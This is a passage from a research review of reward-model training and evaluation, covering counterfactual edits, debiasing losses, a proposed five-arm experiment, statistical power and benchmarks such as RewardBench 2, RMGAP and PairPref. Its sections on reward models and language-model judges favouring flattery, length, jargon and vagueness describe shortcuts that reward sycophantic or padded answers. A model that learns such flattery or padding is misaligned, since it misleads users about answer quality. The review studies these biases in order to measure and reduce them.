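The researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite 300 chosen responses to make them longer or more flattering. The decoder rated the original as the better fit in 87.7% of cases. But when it compared chosen with rejected responses, the chosen one fitted better only 48.7% of the time. Fit is therefore almost unrelated to preference in these data, and it cannot replace the labels. Lu and colleagues add it to the reward model's loss instead:

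−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) + k · [ s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) ] )

If the chosen response fits better, the added term is negative, and reaching the same loss takes a larger score gap. If it fits worse, a smaller gap is enough, so the model learns less from a label that the prompt does not seem to explain.

With this loss, the RewardBench score of a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Most of the gain came from reasoning (82.9% to 89.9%) and hard chat (63.4% to 68.9%). Lu and colleagues report results for the best-performing value of k, which may inflate these figures. Accuracy on safety fell from 89.7% to 88.2%, and from 83.2% to 79.1% for a smaller model based on Gemma-2-2B, because a refusal fits a harmful request less well than a harmful answer does. Lu and colleagues had already switched off the added term for the most extreme 7% of pairs to limit this problem. They also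 warn that a response can fit the prompt well and still be wrong.

### Changing one feature of a response

A counterfactual edit is meant to change one feature of a response and keep everything else the same. If a reward model scores the edited version higher, the feature caused the increase, provided the edit changed nothing else that affects the score.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features of responses: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both versions carried the marks of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote set the human preference. The researchers then compared these votes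 with the choices of four reward models trained on the public Skywork dataset.

The reward models preferred the version with list structure in 89.5% of pairs. This was not an artefact, because people mostly preferred it too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 13% of pairs. But for jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is no better than chance. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time.

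The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. The comparison has to be made pair by pair because similar overall rates can result from different choices. Three large language models acting as judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The jargon result illustrates how an artefact can arise even when people label honestly. In a sample of the training data, when only one response contained jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time, but they liked jargon less in the edited pairs. Real answers with technical terms may often be more expert, while the edit adds only the terms. Training on the original data does not push a reward model to separate jargon from expertise.

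The edits can change content as well as length. In the researchers' example, the longer answer about the benefits of exercise also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions a stress hormone, so someone may prefer it for the added information rather than its length.

Researchers can also search for edits that reverse a reward model's preference. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) finds the words that most affect the model's score and has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, repeating this until the model changes its choice. A successful search shows that the model has a weakness, but not that ordinary paraphrases often expose it.

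### Training remedies and what they cost

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used edits to retrain the reward models. They took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and kept the label. These pairs teach a model that the feature does not make a response better. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, with almost no change on RewardBench.

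However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The retraining penalised both features, although people liked lists and the models had not favoured flattery too strongly before retraining. With only 100 pairs per feature, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the large improvements for vagueness and jargon.

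Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use edits only to decide how much each pair should count. Simple rules neutralise the formatting, wordiness or tone of the chosen response. The method then measures how much the score gap changes and whether the preference reverses. It combines these into a sensitivity s and multiplies the pair's loss by

w = max( 0.1, 1 − s )

A pair whose gap hardly changes keeps nearly its full weight, and a very sensitive pair keeps a tenth. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style is a poor guide to quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The smaller model had scored below chance, so the remedy removed its tendency to pick the wrong answer but only raised its accuracy to chance.

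The weights need to be recomputed as the model trains. When Liu and colleagues computed them only once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, below the 69.0% of ordinary training. Recomputing them throughout training gave 73.1%, but requires the model to score the edited responses repeatedly. The method also leaves the rejected responses unedited, so it can miss shortcuts in those responses.

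Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, penalise a reward model when its scores correlate with any of several features. They compute length and variety of vocabulary by rule and have GPT-4o rate the rest. The features include helpfulness and creativity, so the penalty may also suppress qualities people want. On RM-Bench, the trained model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. Yet it scored only 46.9% on the hard part of that benchmark, so removing the correlations did not stop style from causing errors.

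Dou and colleagues instead train the reward model to attend more to the parts of a conversation that another language model marks as relevant. In comparisons of helpfulness, a chatbot trained with this reward model beat one trained with an ordinary reward model 38% of the time, lost 22% and tied in the rest. The method requires an extra marking step, and any mistakes in the marking become part of the training signal.

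### One experiment with five arms

None of these controls tests by itself whether a language model learns from conditional labels. An experiment could test this by training the same model several times on identical response pairs and changing only the contexts, the labels or the training method.

The pairs need labels that reverse with the context, as in RPR. Responses written to suit a criterion may echo its words, and a criterion written after the vote can leak the label. To avoid both problems, people could write two contexts for each prompt, and a model could then generate responses without seeing either one. Other people would judge the responses under each context, and the researchers would keep the pairs whose winner changes. A careless label can look like a reversal, so a new group of annotators should confirm the labels.

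Each pair enters the data twice, once under each context. One model writes both responses, because models trained on safety pairs from mixed sources could fit the labels by recognising the source of each response. The judge should come from a different model family, since *RewardBench 2* (2025) finds that reward models tend to score text from the model they were built on slightly higher. The two responses should also match in length, say to within 10%. Balanced reversals prevent length alone from predicting the label, but length can still predict it when combined with a context that asks for brevity.

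| Arm | Context in the training prompt | Training |
|---|---|---|
| True context | The context in which people gave the label | DPO |
| Context removed | None | DPO |
| Context shuffled | A context from a different, randomly chosen prompt | DPO |
| Labels flipped | The true context | DPO with chosen and rejected responses exchanged |
| SFT | The true context | SFT on the chosen responses only |

All arms start from the same model and train for the same number of updates. DPO and SFT work best at different learning rates, so each method should get the same number of tuning trials. Every arm should use at least five random seeds and the same five orderings of the data.

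The main outcome should measure whether the trained model adapts its responses to the context. For each test prompt, the model writes one response for each of two contexts, and a judge who knows one of the contexts picks the response that suits it better. A model that ignores contexts scores 50%, however well it writes. The test should use new prompts and new criteria, because rewording a familiar criterion would not show whether the skill carries over to new ones. A separate win rate on ordinary prompts, without contexts, would show whether general quality changed.

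### What each result would rule out

"Better" and "worse" in the table refer to the main outcome, compared with the model before training unless the row names another arm.

| Result | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| True context better than context shuffled | Any varied text in the prompt would have helped as much |
| True context and context shuffled equally better | The model learned what the contexts mean |
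| True context better, labels flipped worse | The texts alone caused the gain, whatever the labels |
| True context and labels flipped equally better | The direction of the labels caused the gain |
| Context removed better | The gain requires a preference signal |
| True context better than SFT | Copying the chosen responses is enough |
| SFT as good as true context | The gain requires rejected responses |
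| True context better on familiar criteria only | The model learned to apply contexts in general |

The shuffled arm is the most important comparison for testing whether context matters, because shuffling breaks the connection between contexts and labels but keeps the prompt's format, which removing the context would change. A model that beats the shuffled arm may understand the criterion, or it may only have learned to repeat the criterion's words. Restating the test criteria in words that do not appear in likely answers would help distinguish the two.

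Training should not change the context-removed arm's performance, because the opposite labels on each pair cancel out. If performance improves anyway, the researchers should look for a fault, such as imbalanced data or a judge that favours some side effect of training.

Flipping the labels swaps the two contexts' winners, so each response is still chosen once and rejected once. The texts are therefore the same as in the true-context arm, and only their match with the contexts differs. The effects in the two arms may differ in size, because a chat model that already follows most contexts can improve only slightly but can get much worse. A gain of 3 points with true labels and a loss of 20 with flipped labels would still be evidence that the labels matter.

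If SFT does as well as DPO, the experiment needs another arm that uses SFT on the same responses without the contexts. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether SFT taught the model to follow the contexts or only improved the writing of a model that already followed them. The main outcome only partly solves this problem, because a model that writes better may also follow instructions better.

Researchers can run the first four arms with a reward model too, measuring how often it scores the labelled winner higher. *RewardAnything* (2025) includes a comparison of this kind, in which removing the stated principles from both training and use significantly reduced the reward model's accuracy. In the five-arm data, a reward model without contexts must score 50%. The Bradley-Terry loss treats the two responses symmetrically, so if true labels give 80% accuracy, flipped labels should give about 20%,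 provided the scoring layer starts near zero. A large departure from this symmetry would suggest an error in the code or the data.

### How small an effect a test can detect

Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if the test is too small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. If a model's true win rate is p and each prompt gives a win or a loss, the standard error of the measured rate on n prompts is

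√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a win rate of 33%, the standard error is √(0.33 × 0.67 / 805) = 0.017, or about 1.7 percentage points. If two models each have this error and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 2.3 points. A 95% interval extends about 4.6 points on either side, so a measured gain of one point is compatible with anything from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 5.6.

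In practice, both models answer the same prompts, and some prompts are easier to win than others. Paired scoring takes advantage of this by comparing the models prompt by prompt. Prompts on which both win or both lose add almost nothing to the error, which becomes roughly

√( q / n )

where q is the share of prompts on which only one of the two models wins. If the results were independent, q would be 44% and the error would again be 2.3 points. If q is 22%, the error falls to 1.7 points, and if q is 10%, to 1.1. Pairing needs no new data, but it does need the results for each prompt, and a reader who has only the two averages cannot do it.

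Graded judgments remove another source of noise. With win-or-loss scoring, a judge records a full win whether it is 55% or 99% confident in a response, so the results of close cases are nearly random. Recording the judge's confidence instead gives close cases scores near 0.5. A win-or-loss score with an average of 0.33 has a standard deviation of 0.47. If we assume for illustration that graded scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error of one model's average falls from 1.7 points to 1.1. Grading does not correct a judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers.

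The table combines the two improvements. The paired rows assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores on the same prompt. The last column gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point at the 5% significance level.

| Scoring | Standard error of the difference, 805 prompts | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss, unpaired | 2.3 points | 35,000 |
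| Win or loss, paired | 1.7 points | 17,000 |
| Graded, paired | 1.1 points | 7,000 |

Even the best of these methods would usually fail to detect a one-point effect on AlpacaEval 2. Pan and colleagues gained 0.8 and 1.4 points by using worse rejected responses, but these gains are too small to show whether the preference gap matters.

The same test can still detect larger differences. Mao and colleagues used reward models to choose the pairs for DPO, then measured length-controlled win rates. The win rate was 40.6% with their own reward model, 39.5% with an earlier remedy called RRM, and 30.5% with an ordinary reward model. With an unpaired standard error of about 2.4 points, the 1.1-point lead over RRM could easily be chance, but the 10.1-point lead over the ordinary reward model is unlikely to be.

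These are averages over three training runs, which reduces the effect of variation between runs but not the error from the choice of test prompts, since every run answers the same ones. Adding prompts would reduce that error but not the variation between runs. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two arms with five independent runs each has a standard error of 0.6 points from seed variation alone. Combining this with the 1.1 points from paired and graded scoring gives a total standard error of 1.2 points, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

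The five arms also allow ten pairwise comparisons, and with that many, one may well look significant by chance. The researchers should specify the main comparison before they begin, and the best candidate is true context against shuffled context.

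## Which downstream evaluations detect a real effect

On a good test of a changed dataset, the trained model's score rises if the model has learned the intended preference and stays the same if it has only picked up a habit such as writing longer answers. Most tests in common use meet only part of this standard, and sampling error can hide a gain of a point or two even on a test that meets all of it.

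### Giveaways in RewardBench

Many of the experiments on label form and debiasing used RewardBench. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) argues that the benchmark no longer suits strong reward models. In its mathematics prompts, the chosen solution puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A reward model can therefore pick the right solution by its format. For some of the hard chat prompts, GPT-4 decided which response was better, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. The best models also score above 95%, so there is little room to show an improvement.

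New training data could raise a RewardBench score just because more of its chosen responses contain boxed answers. CARP, which includes a response's fit to the prompt in the reward model's loss, gained most on reasoning and hard chat, the two parts where known cues give away the chosen response. Its gain may be real, but it needs to be confirmed on a benchmark without such cues.

### What RewardBench 2 changed

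*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% when there are two responses. *RewardBench 2* took about 70% of its prompts from unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, and checked that none appeared in twenty common evaluations. If a reward model benchmark shares prompts with a later test of the language model, familiarity with those prompts can raise both scores.

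Several domains also make it harder for a reward model to score well by using particular shortcuts. In the instruction-following domain, the same model wrote all four responses to a prompt, and they differ in whether they obey a constraint such as avoiding the letter u. In the Focus domain, the rejected responses are competent answers to slightly different questions. A reward model that ignored the prompt would have little basis for telling them from the chosen response, so a rise in the Focus score is fairly direct evidence that the model uses the prompt. The Ties domain contains questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on it when the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among its scores for right answers.

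Leading reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. The format alone could account for much of the drop, because a model that orders 90% of pairs correctly, with independent errors, would rank the correct response above all three others only 73% of the time.

The two benchmarks agree closely on reward models that the builders trained themselves, and less closely on models from other developers. The builders suggest that some of those developers may have tuned their models to the original benchmark.

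### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning results

*RewardBench 2* tested whether its score predicts downstream performance by having 113 reward models choose among 16 responses by Tülu-3-8B-SFT to each prompt in seven tests, which covered mathematics, coding, factual questions and general requests. The score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result. The responses came from a fairly weak model because stronger models answered so many prompts correctly that the choice of reward model made little difference.

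They then used 17 reward models to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). In this form of reinforcement learning, the language model, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, and a version trained with DPO on the Tülu preference data averaged 60.3.

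| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, trained on data that include the PPO prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

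The Llama-based reward models scored highest on the benchmark and were the best at choosing among finished responses, but they hardly improved the policy. The nine reward models in the first row differ by up to 19 points on the benchmark, while the policies trained against them with PPO differ by at most 1.2 points.

The correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is 0.72 across all 17 models, but −0.72 without the three models trained on flipped labels. Excluding those three also lowers the correlation for best-of-N, from 0.92 to 0.66. The benchmark can therefore identify a broken reward model, but it is a poor predictor of which working reward model will train the best policy.

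The researchers conclude that a reward model should start from the same line of post-trained models as the policy. Their evidence comes from three Llama-based models and one policy, although the gap remained when they repeated the training with a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model. Other reward model benchmarks also failed to predict the gap.

### A higher benchmark score from different data

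Four of the 17 reward models are especially relevant to data composition because they differ only in their preference data. They share a starting model, learning rate and number of passes through the data.

| Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, one run | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tülu, another run | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
| Skywork | 65.6 | 49.2 | 58.5 |
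| Both | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |

Replacing the Tülu data with Skywork data raised the benchmark score by about 6 points but lowered the best-of-16 result by about 4. The two Tülu runs differ by less than a point on every measure, so either change is unlikely to be due to chance. The PPO difference is closer in size to the variation between runs, and PPO used Tülu prompts, which puts the Skywork model at a disadvantage.

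Both changes may be real. In the researchers' best models of each type, Skywork data improved the Focus score from 71.3 to 93.7 and safety from 81.1 to 88.0, while factuality fell from 74.3 to 62.9. The best-of-16 tests depend on factual accuracy but don't test safety or include good answers to the wrong question. An average across domains can therefore rise because the data improved skills that those tests don't use. The Skywork set is also much smaller (80,000 pairs against 270,000), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pairs' content.

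### Reward models and text from their own base model

The same researchers tested whether reward models favour the model they were built on. Eight models answered 977 prompts, and each reward model ranked the eight responses to each prompt. Reward models built on Tülu ranked Tülu's responses higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did, and the other families showed the same pattern. Since every reward model ranked the same texts, differences in their quality cannot explain this. The preference was slight, but it remained when they separated the reward models by training data. Training on Tülu data also made reward models rank Tülu's responses higher, whatever their base.

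This preference does not by itself explain the PPO results, because every response during PPO comes from the same policy, and a bonus that all of them receive cancels out. It matters more when a reward model ranks responses from different models, for example when builders assemble preference pairs or compare two trained systems.

### Accuracy and the spread of scores

Accuracy can fail to predict policy gains partly because it records which of two responses scores higher but not by how much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025), cited in *RewardBench 2*, found that reinforcement learning also depends on how much the reward model's scores vary across the policy's own responses to a prompt.

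The policy gradient shows why. Leaving out the pull towards the reference model, it is

g = E { [ r(x, y) − r̄ ] · ∇ log π(y|x) }

where the average E runs over the policy's own responses and r̄ is their mean reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

‖g‖ ≤ √Var(r) · √( E ‖∇ log π(y|x)‖² )

If the reward model gives all the policy's responses nearly the same score, the variance of the scores is close to zero and so is the gradient, even if the model ranks every response correctly.

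Suppose a policy writes a good response half the time and a bad one otherwise, and PPO uses β = 0.05, as in the experiments above. Reward model X always scores the good response higher, but only by 0.01. Reward model Y scores the good response higher by 0.1 on 90% of prompts and lower by 0.1 on the rest. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by e^(gap/β), which is 1.2 for X and 7.4 for Y. Although X is more accurate, it raises the share of good responses to only 55%, while Y raises it to 80%.

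Best-of-N sampling would favour X because it uses only the order of the scores. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy follows best-of-N results more closely than PPO results. A developer could improve PPO results with X by lowering β, but no single β works if the scores are nearly equal on some prompts and widely spread on others.

The benchmark responses also differ from those the policy generates in training. A reward model may easily separate a GPT-4o answer from a 7B model's answer, yet barely distinguish two answers by the policy. A dataset builder who wants to predict PPO results should therefore measure the reward model's accuracy and score variance on the policy's responses.

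### A closer link with reinforcement learning

*Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger relation between its benchmark, MRMBench, and PPO results. MRMBench freezes the reward model and trains a small linear classifier to predict a label from the list of numbers the model uses to compute a response's score, rather than comparing responses. Six separate tasks cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. High accuracy on a task means that the list contains information about that property.

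The researchers trained ten reward models, using two sizes of Llama and five amounts of preference data from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. They used each one to train the same policy with PPO and then measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2 or, for harmlessness, on a safety test. The correlation between probe accuracy and win rate was above 0.8 for each of the six properties.

With only ten models, a correlation of 0.8 is compatible with true values from about 0.3 to 0.95. The ten also differ mainly in data quantity and model size, and almost any sensible measure of a reward model improves with both. All ten were built on Llama Instruct models, so a mismatch between reward model and policy could not affect the correlation as it did in the *RewardBench 2* experiments. A fairer comparison would run both benchmarks on reward models built on different models and trained on different kinds of data.

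A probe can also find a property that the reward does not use. For example, a reward model that prefers long answers and one that prefers short answers may both represent length accurately. On the complexity task in the easier version of the benchmark, five public reward models all have an accuracy of 90.9%. Their classifiers most likely give the most common label every time, in which case the task does not distinguish the models.

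Wang and colleagues also used the internal summaries during PPO, dropping responses whose summaries lay far from every group of labelled examples. A GPT-4 judge preferred the resulting policy to its comparison model 62.5% of the time, compared with about 57% for ordinary PPO. Dropping the same number of responses at random gave a win rate of 54.3%, so the gain did not come from training on less data.

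### The same responses under different prompts

None of these benchmarks shows whether a reward model changes its choice when the context changes. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four responses. The responses in each set answer the same request but differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the best choice. In one set about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response suits a prompt for a precise legal definition, while a longer, casual one suits a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers.

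Each response wins under its own prompt and loses under the other three. As with the RPR data, a reward model that ignored the prompt would score exactly 50% on pairs and pick the best of four responses 25% of the time. The table shows four of the 24 systems that Zhou and Li tested.

| System | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
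| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rank all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked to rank all four | 58.23% | 36.84% | 1.64% |

The highest best-of-four score, 49.27%, is nearly twice the 25% chance rate. It is also higher than the models' 70% accuracy on pairs would suggest, because picking the best of four means winning three comparisons, and a 70% success rate on each would give only 34% if errors were independent. Zhou and Li instead interpret the drop from 70% as a sign that accuracy on pairs does not carry over to best-of-N selection.

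The last column is hard to interpret on its own. A ranking counts as consistent only if all four responses stay in the same order under three wordings of a prompt, but three of those responses are wrong, and their relative order may not matter. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on the prompt would be perfectly consistent. Consistency is therefore informative only for models whose best-of-four score is well above 25%.

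RMGAP shares a weakness with the RPR data. The model that wrote each prompt was given all four responses, so the prompt may point to the intended response more plainly than a real user's would. Zhou and Li filtered the data with other models and inspected a fifth of it by hand. They did not train a policy with any of the reward models, and they acknowledge that benchmark gains may not carry over to a trained policy.

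Training on conditional labels should raise a reward model's RMGAP score if the model learns to use the context. The score should not rise just because the chosen responses are better written in general, since RMGAP's prompts favour each response equally often.

### Remembered preferences that should not always apply

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) applies a similar idea to assistants that remember what users like. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the stored preference and the user's request fixed and changes only the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in one version but not the other. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. In one version the user has enough credit for a hand-poured cup, and in the other only enough for coffee from the self-serve urn.

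In the selection test, the assistant chooses among the same four replies in a pair of situations, one where the preference fits and one where it doesn't. It succeeds on the pair only if it follows the preference in the first situation and, in the second, chooses a reply that neither follows the preference nor is off-topic. An assistant that always followed the preference would be right in half of the situations but succeed on none of the pairs. Random choice would succeed on 12.5% of pairs.

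The builders also used a control similar to a response-only baseline. They showed a model the request and the four replies, without the preference or the situation, and dropped any pair for which the model picked the preference-following reply more than once in three attempts. When they later left the situation out of the test, the difference in preference use between the two halves of a pair fell to nearly zero, which shows that the assistants' choices had depended on the situation.

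The eight assistants tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs when choosing a reply, but on 3.6% to 18.3% when writing their own. When writing replies, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. This happened about as often on pairs where the same assistant had chosen correctly in both situations.

The two success rates are not directly comparable, because a written pair must pass four judgments and the researchers excluded pairs with answers that covered both possibilities. Some of the failures are also debatable. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised the user with little credit to skip the urn and buy coffee at another shop later. The judge counted this as a failure to fit the situation, but some users with that preference might welcome the advice.

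Still, a test of choosing between finished replies can't replace a test of writing them. Conditional labels may improve a reward model or a multiple-choice score while the policy still writes the same answer in every situation. Lu and colleagues compared finished assistants rather than training data, so their results do not show whether conditional labels would help.

### Votes on everyday requests

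Real votes avoid the artificial contexts, but the reasons for the preferences are again missing. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) collected 10,794 votes from LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, on creative and everyday requests. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the response pairs and considered both responses acceptable in more than 92% of them. Seven reward models that had scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on *RewardBench 2* averaged 60.0% to 68.7% accuracy in predicting the votes in two held-out test sets.

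Jia and colleagues take the narrow range of scores on the votes as evidence that people have no single shared preference on such requests. Part of the narrowing comes from the number of options, because guessing gives 25% on most of *RewardBench 2* but 50% on the votes. With chance rescaled to 0% and a perfect score to 100%, the models range from 45% to 79% on *RewardBench 2* and from 20% to 37% on the votes. The range on the votes is then half as wide, whereas with raw scores it is nearly two thirds narrower. The two sets of scores also correlate at about 0.8, although the three highest-scoring models on both come from the same developer and account for much of the correlation.

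The researchers then had GPT-4o write criteria favouring each response in a pair, which turned every pair into two examples with opposite labels. GPT-4.1 reached 92% accuracy with the criteria, and a 4-billion-parameter reward model trained on such examples reached 97%. Because GPT-4o wrote the criteria to fit the responses, high accuracy does not show that a model can predict what people want, and the same is true of the criteria written after Chatbot Arena votes. GPT-4.1 was about 6 points less accurate when the criterion opposed the original vote. Jin and colleagues found a similar bias towards default preferences with Omni-Reward.

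DailyBench, the same project's benchmark, lets users rank models on 522 everyday requests by a criterion they choose. Among 12 models available in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first for detailed analysis and last for concise, readable answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rankings were the reverse. A single general win rate hides such reversals, and the ranking it gives depends on whether the judge prefers detail or concision.

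### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval 2 corrects for its judge's liking for long answers by fitting a logistic regression to the verdicts. In simplified form,

P(model beats baseline) = σ( a + b·t + c·h )

Here a is the model's general advantage over the baseline, t is the difference in length between the two answers, rescaled to between −1 and 1, and h describes how difficult the prompt is. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction after setting t to zero. It estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if both answers were equally long.

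Suppose a model's answers are usually much longer than the baseline's, with the length term t at 0.8, and the regression gives a = −0.4 and b = 1. If we ignore prompt difficulty, the raw win rate is σ(a + bt) = σ(0.4), or about 60%. Controlling for length sets t to 0, which lowers the win rate to σ(a) = σ(−0.4), or about 40%, so the model no longer beats the baseline.

The correction works best when a model's answers are sometimes longer and sometimes shorter than the baseline's. If training has made every answer longer, there are no verdicts near t = 0, and the estimate depends on the shape of the curve. The regression also can't separate padding from useful detail, because both make an answer longer; separating them requires a counterfactual edit. A data change that teaches a model to use lists or a confident tone can raise the length-controlled win rate as much as the raw one, since the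 correction covers neither feature.

### When the judge shares the labeller's tastes

If the same model or closely related models label the pairs, filter them and judge the result, the same preferences can affect all three steps. The experiment can then show a gain that other readers would not see.

Suppose a reward model scores each response as q + s, where q is the response's quality and s is how much the reward model's own bias favors it. Both are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Someone building a preference dataset samples five responses to each prompt and uses the highest-scoring one as the chosen response. On average, its score is 1.64 above the mean, with half of that from quality and half from bias. If a trained model reproduced the chosen responses exactly, a judge with the same bias would measure an improvement of 1.64, while a judge without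 it would measure 0.82. If the five responses were equally good, the judge with the same bias would still measure an improvement of 1.16.

Using a model as the judge can bias an evaluation, and GPT-4's verdicts on RewardBench's hard chat prompts are an example. *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that GPT-4 prefers its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. The same concern applies to Janus's scores and the UltraRM win rates. In PairPref, one model both checked the test items and judged the written answers.

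Judges with different names are not always independent. Two reward models may share a base model or training data, and *RewardBench 2* found that either can affect which responses a reward model favours. A stronger check is to have people, or a judge from another model family, compare the same outputs again. If the gain mostly disappears, it probably came from shared preferences. Tests with checkable answers avoid this problem, but they can't measure whether a model has adapted to a user.

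### What each evaluation can detect

| Evaluation | Real effect it can detect | What it can miss or misread |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | A reward model that gets clear pairs wrong | Answer format and GPT-4's tastes can raise the score; strong models are near the ceiling |
| *RewardBench 2* | A broken reward model; gains in a particular skill, including use of the prompt | Which working reward model will train the best policy |
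| Best-of-N on checkable tasks | Better ordering of one model's own responses | Score gaps too small for reinforcement learning; skills outside the tasks |
| PPO or DPO, then checkable tasks | Gains in the policy's knowledge and reasoning | Adaptation to a user or situation |
| MRMBench | Whether a reward model represents a property | Whether its score uses that property, and in which direction |
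| RMGAP | Whether a reward model changes its choice with the prompt | Matching of words between prompt and response; effects on a policy |
| PairPref, choosing a reply | Whether an assistant recognises when a preference applies | Whether it would write a suitable answer itself |
| PairPref, writing a reply | Whether written answers change with the situation | Reasonable answers that the judge rejects |
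| LMArena votes without criteria | Agreement with the typical voter | Consistent minority preferences |
| Length-controlled win rate | Answers that the judge prefers for reasons other than length | Tastes for format or tone, and any taste the judge shares with the labeller |
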